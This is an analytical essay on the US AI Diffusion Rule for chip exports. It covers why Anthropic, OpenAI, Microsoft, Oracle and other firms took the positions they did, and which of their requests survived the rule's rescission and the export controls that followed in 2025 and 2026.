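Google and Amazon also criticised the rule, though SemiAnalysis expected it to help them. When the host of ChinaTalk called this surprising, Goodrich replied that industries rarely welcome a new regulator and compared the companies to carmakers that had resisted seat belts. A company may also prefer a market without limits to one in which the limits hurt its rivals more. Google had a more specific reason to object. Patel said on the podcast that ByteDance was one of its top cloud customers too.

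### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic asked the government to keep limits that Amazon had criticised and a rule that Google considered burdensome, even though both companies had invested in Anthropic and rented it computing power. The public disagreement was fairly mild, since neither company had said much about the rule. If SemiAnalysis was right, the rule would also have strengthened both companies against smaller cloud providers.

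The rule could have made it cheaper for Anthropic to rent chips. If Nvidia could sell fewer chips in Tier 2 countries, it would have more to sell in the United States, and cloud companies there might lower their prices. Anthropic would have lost little, because it could still sell access to its models over the internet.

Evidence from early 2025 does not support this explanation very well. Patel and colleagues wrote in January that H100 prices were "tanking", which suggests that those chips, at least, were not scarce. Patel also said on ChinaTalk that the West was short of data centre space, so Nvidia could not redirect every chip there. Cheaper chips would have been of limited use to Anthropic if its suppliers had nowhere to install them.

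The potential saving looks much larger in hindsight. Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that Anthropic needed well over 5 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that year, at a rental cost of roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. A 1 per cent fall in that price would save about $500 million on 5 gigawatts. But Anthropic probably did not foresee such a need when it wrote to the government in March 2025.

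OpenAI is a better test of the idea because it also rented its chips and would have gained from lower prices. Ontiveros and colleagues value its contracts at one site in Abilene, Texas, at close to $10 billion a year. Yet OpenAI wanted to send more chips abroad. Protection from competitors doesn't explain the difference between the two firms either, because the rule's restrictions on training frontier models outside Tier 1 would have held back possible rivals to both.

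Anthropic's beliefs about AI explain its position better than its business does, especially its forecast that powerful AI could arrive as early as late 2026. Patel and colleagues also thought the case for the rule depended on timing. They considered it justified if AI would soon determine which country led the world, but harmful to American competitiveness if AI took longer to affect the economy.

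Beliefs also explain some details of Anthropic's position. It had no obvious way to make money from a lower threshold for small orders, but the request makes sense for a company worried about smuggling. Its forecast was still partly tied to its business, because a company that sells frontier models benefits when governments and investors think those models will soon be very powerful.

### OpenAI as a future tenant

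OpenAI's position also suited the data centres it was planning abroad. It sent its letter in March 2025, and in May it joined the Stargate UAE project in Abu Dhabi. Ontiveros and colleagues expected G42 and its cloud business, Core42, to set up the chips there. If G42 had owned them, they would not have counted towards any American company's 7 per cent limit. G42 would have needed national validated status, which allowed up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027.

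OpenAI and its partners planned to use a gigawatt of power in the UAE. That is enough to run more than 700,000 H100s, over twice G42's allowance, and newer chips would exceed the allowance by more. Moving the UAE into Tier 1 would have removed the problem.

Each firm's requests suited its own way of expanding abroad. OpenAI asked for a larger Tier 1. Microsoft, which owned its chips, also objected to limits on what American companies could build.

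OpenAI's business may have shaped its position, but it is unclear whether the company had settled on the UAE when it wrote its letter. Its proposal could also have worked against the company if the UAE had stayed in Tier 2, because G42 might then have had to give up control of the data centre.

### Why six firms cannot settle the cause

The rule's defender had no cloud business, and its fiercest critic, Oracle, was probably the most exposed to the limits. With only six firms, this match could be a coincidence. Picking a defender and a fiercest critic at random from the six would give one of the two developers without a cloud business as the defender and Oracle as the critic 1 time in 15 (2/6 × 1/5). That isn't especially unlikely for a pattern that people noticed only afterwards.

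Anthropic and OpenAI had no cloud business, but they were also young companies founded to build advanced AI, so their leaders may have thought differently about its risks. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were older companies with large businesses besides AI. A difference between the two groups' positions could therefore come from what they sold or from their leaders' beliefs about AI's risks.

Meta and xAI would have been useful comparisons because both owned many chips without running a large public cloud, but their positions are unclear. CoreWeave is slightly more useful. Like Oracle, it was a smaller cloud provider, but Patel and colleagues expected it to be largely unaffected because it would keep expanding in Tier 1. Its chief executive's criticism in the Senate was much milder than Oracle's. That fits the idea that exposure abroad mattered more than size, although one more company does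 not prove it.

Goodrich suggested on ChinaTalk that people watch what the companies told their shareholders. He said some firms had previously called a regulation catastrophic and then told investors it would have no effect. Statements to shareholders could show whether a company really expected to lose money, but not why it took its position, because executives can sincerely believe an argument that also protects their sales.

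## Which requests survived the rule's rescission

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying and before comments closed. Ending the rule did not settle the firms' requests. The department promised a replacement, but took 18 months to publish even the formal rescission.

### The reasons and the guidance

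The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons for the rescission: the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officers not to enforce the rule. BIS promised "a much simpler rule" in its place, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

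Both reasons resemble objections the companies had raised. Google had complained of burdens, and Microsoft had objected to putting friendly countries in Tier 2. But the companies may not have persuaded anyone, since foreign governments had protested too, as Morrison Foerster points out, and Trump's officials had little attachment to a Biden rule. BIS also acted before the comment period ended, so it cannot have weighed every comment.

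The rescission announcement did not repeat the critics' main factual claim, that capped countries would buy Chinese chips. BIS addressed Chinese chips more directly in one of three guidance documents it issued that day, where it warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend line. In another, it advised them on how to spot diversion.

The third concerned the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. An exporter might need a licence if it knew such a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Oracle had wanted controls on use, but this one was narrow because an exporter rarely knows what a customer's customer will do with a model.

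### Eighteen months as unenforced law

The web version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced", while the PDF used "initiated", which was more accurate because BIS had not yet changed the regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

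GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, found that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress vote to overturn new regulations. The order was final, covered every company, applied to future conduct and removed duties that the Diffusion Rule imposed. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing to review. Commerce argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, but GAO replied that this discretion lets an agency choose which cases to pursue, not set aside a whole regulation.

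According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), BIS had not sent its rescission announcement to Congress, so the Diffusion Rule was still law. An exporter that shipped 50,000 H100s to Poland in early 2026 without a licence would have broken the rule, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their exports against the rule, since the government has five years to bring an export case.

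In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of a restricted country group, which would have ended the old licence requirement for AI chips there. Covington explains that BIS kept the requirement for most buyers by relying on the worldwide licence clause that the Diffusion Rule had left in the regulations.

The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, when it was published in the Federal Register as part of the rule on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. That is true of the caps but less accurate for the clause the bureau had used for the UAE.

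According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the Diffusion Rule remain in force. One is the licence exception for companies that develop and make chips, which OpenAI and TechNet had asked to keep. The other is BIS's worldwide control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The November rule is another interim final rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027, so details could still change.

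### The caps, and the draft that would have replaced them

Every critic of the quantity limits got what it wanted. BIS never applied the country caps, the company allowances or the 50, 25 and 7 per cent shares, and in November 2026 it removed them from the regulations.

For about two weeks in early 2026, though, a new system of thresholds was under formal review. Commerce sent a draft to the White House's regulatory office on 26 February. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* gives the main steps, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

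- up to 1,000 chips: a faster, simpler approval
- medium-sized projects: clearance from Commerce before applying for a licence, disclosure of the buyer's business, and inspections by American officials
- 200,000 chips or more for one organisation in one country: security assurances from the host government, and investment in AI infrastructure in the United States

If a GB300 counts for about 2.5 H100s, as the similar GB200 does, the bottom step ended at roughly 2,500 H100-equivalents and the top step began at roughly 500,000. The draft was much looser than the Diffusion Rule on very large projects, since it set no fixed ceiling. It was stricter on allies, because it would have brought back the worldwide licence that Oracle had attacked. A German company could have bought any number of chips under the Diffusion Rule by signing a certificate, but would have needed permission under the draft.

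Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, and the government gave no reason. Freifeld reported that a U.S. official told Reuters it "was always a draft and remains a draft". The official agenda had described the project as a way to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace it with a "more streamlined framework" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026), so the withdrawal also delayed the formal rescission.

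### What happened to the security conditions

Microsoft had asked the government to drop the caps and keep the security conditions, but the government only dropped the caps. The conditions applied to companies with validated status. According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, BIS deleted the validated end user provisions for data centres in November 2026. This would also have removed the requirements for FedRAMP High security, guards, staff checks and windowless server rooms.

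Brad Smith's four conditions from the Senate hearing in May 2025 had mixed success. One was that trusted providers should run the data centres. BIS adopted a version of this when it exempted American companies from the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The exemption depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on how secure its data centres are.

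Smith also wanted controls to stop the Chinese military from using chips remotely. The November rule goes further and covers large-scale use by any company headquartered in China. To prevent diversion, data centres and exporters must now investigate who owns and controls their customers. Nothing clearly replaces his remaining condition, a common standard of physical security and cybersecurity. BIS can still attach such terms to an individual licence, but an American cloud company building in Johor no longer needs a licence.

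### Partner countries and the Gulf agreements

Most former Tier 2 countries got the access that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had wanted for them. Poland and Switzerland can import any number of chips without a licence, as they could before January 2025. They did not have to sign anything or endorse OpenAI's democratic principles.

The exceptions include several of the countries where the companies most wanted to build. Smith had said that nine countries, including Singapore and Indonesia, belonged outside Tier 2. Local companies in those two now need a licence for even a small order. Saudi buyers also need one, as they have since 2023.

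The US and the UAE signed a technology agreement in May 2025, and BIS put its chip provisions into regulation 14 months later. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows the Emirati government, G42 and G42's cloud business Core42 to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. It also allows eight American companies to do so, which Covington lists as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies, including Anthropic, can apply, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has.

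Smith had argued that firms like G42 should be able to qualify as trusted providers, and G42 and Core42 currently do. They will lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then, though they could apply again. This condition resembles OpenAI's suggestion in March 2025 that large data centres might have to be controlled by a company from a trusted country.

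The table compares a few buyers under the two systems. None has a Chinese parent or rents out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Diffusion Rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence; more with a licence or validated status | Any number without a licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Same as in Poland | A licence for any number |
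| American cloud company in Malaysia | Up to 7 per cent of its computing power, with universal status | Any number without a licence, if the exporter files reports |
| G42 in the UAE | Up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, with national status | Any number without a licence, until April 2027 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Up to 7 per cent of its computing power, with universal status | Any number without a licence |

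American cloud companies gained the most from the rescission. The Diffusion Rule had limited both them and their foreign competitors in Malaysia, but the current rules mainly restrict the competitors. Oracle, which was probably the most exposed to the 7 per cent limit, can now put as much of its computing power in Malaysia as it likes, provided it monitors who rents it.

Anthropic and TechNet had both wanted the government to allow more chip exports in return for stronger security agreements. The UAE deal is the clearest example. BIS justified it partly by citing the UAE's own export control system and the American export control officer stationed there. But it also cited military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, neither of which makes chips harder to smuggle. According to Tom's Hardware, licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia reportedly required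 a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent in their own countries. The withdrawn draft would have made a similar condition a general rule for the largest projects.

BIS has not published a way for the five countries with new licence requirements to get better terms. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. This approach is closer to the think tank IAPS's proposal of strict limits for countries that let chips through than to Anthropic's idea of letting well-behaved countries move up.

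The government also began to promote exports, as OpenAI had urged. An executive order of 23 July 2025, issued alongside the White House's AI Action Plan, called for selling the American AI "stack" abroad. The resulting American AI Exports Program opened on 16 March 2026, three days after Commerce withdrew its draft rule. Fudan University describes the programme and the draft rule as separate initiatives run by different parts of the Commerce Department. The programme supports packages of American technology for foreign buyers but does not replace the licensing rules, so a Malaysian company that wanted a package could still need a licence for the chips.

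### Small orders and BIS's resources

Anthropic had asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip threshold below which orders needed no licence. According to Gayed, BIS instead abolished both this exception and the worldwide licence requirement that had made it necessary. The result is stricter than Anthropic's request in some countries and looser in others. A Malaysian shell company now needs a licence for even a single H100, while a shell company in a country that BIS has not singled out can order 100,000 without a licence if it hides its Chinese owner.

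That hidden owner would still make the sale illegal. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies with a parent in China need a licence wherever they take delivery, and that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. But a seller has to discover the Chinese parent first, and this weakness worried Anthropic. The five-country list reduces the problem only until smugglers move to a country not on it, which BIS anticipated by letting the commerce secretary add countries.

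Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and TechNet had all asked for more resources for BIS. The rescission could not provide them, because Congress sets the agency's budget. Later policy added to BIS's work by requiring it to review licences for five more countries, judge which data centres serve Chinese customers, and handle exporters' reports, which Gayed says are monthly. Existing data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so many applications could arrive at once.

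The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also seems to have had limited control over its most important AI rule of 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the decisions were made outside the agency, more BIS staff might not have produced a replacement sooner.

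### Controls on who uses the chips

Oracle wanted the government to regulate dangerous uses of computing power instead of counting chips by country. The November rule moves partway toward that approach. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

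BIS closed much of that gap by requiring a licence for the chips that run the service if the exporter knows that a Chinese company will rent more than about 760 H100-equivalents. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Sites that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one customer among linked buildings. In its account, Morrison Foerster does not suggest that BIS adds up what a customer rents from unconnected cloud companies, which was one of the difficulties with Oracle's plan.

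The control depends mostly on the customer's nationality and the quantity of computing power. BIS does not have to establish whether a Chinese company is training a frontier model or running a chatbot, because the control covers both. BIS made one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems that choose which products or videos people see. To use this exception, a cloud company has to know what its customer is running, which may be hard if the customer controls its own software.

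The exception matters to ByteDance, whose main product recommends videos. It also matters to Oracle if SemiAnalysis was right that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. Oracle could keep hosting TikTok's recommendations without this licence, but large-scale training of ByteDance's language models would require one. Oracle no longer faces the limits on where it could build, but the use-based rule may restrict ByteDance.

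The government also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which Oracle had opposed from the start. But in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes. That order went further than the Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted ordinary use of models over the internet.

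### Anthropic and Microsoft after the rule

In April 2025 the administration restricted direct sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, meeting one of Anthropic's March requests, but it reversed that decision in July. When the White House published its AI Action Plan the same month, Anthropic strongly agreed with the plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power and criticised the H20 reversal as inconsistent with that aim.

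Anthropic based its argument on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, which limits how fast it can run a large model. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth and that Huawei could not make enough chips anyway. This comparison was more careful than the one in its April comment, which had ranked chips by computing power per watt. Anthropic did not use the occasion to ask for the Diffusion Rule's caps or worldwide licence requirement back.

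In January 2026 the government loosened its policy on China further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to U.S. customers. So a percentage limit on chip exports survived, but it applies to China, where the Diffusion Rule had kept a near-total ban, and not to Poland or India.

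In February 2025, Smith wanted a shorter, simpler rule. By July 2026, with the caps gone, he was objecting to "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said businesses could not plan without rules (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He was speaking mainly about the restrictions on new AI models, and he thought the government had been right to act on a security risk in Anthropic's case. But he repeated his earlier argument that foreign customers need certainty of supply.

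Smith's remarks also fit the history of the chip rules. For 18 months the regulations contained a system that BIS would not enforce, and exporters had to work out the real policy from announcements and guidance. The November rule gave them a text to follow, but the power to add countries leaves some of the problem Smith raised unsolved. A Philippine company planning a data centre can buy its chips freely today but cannot be sure of buying the next generation on the same terms.
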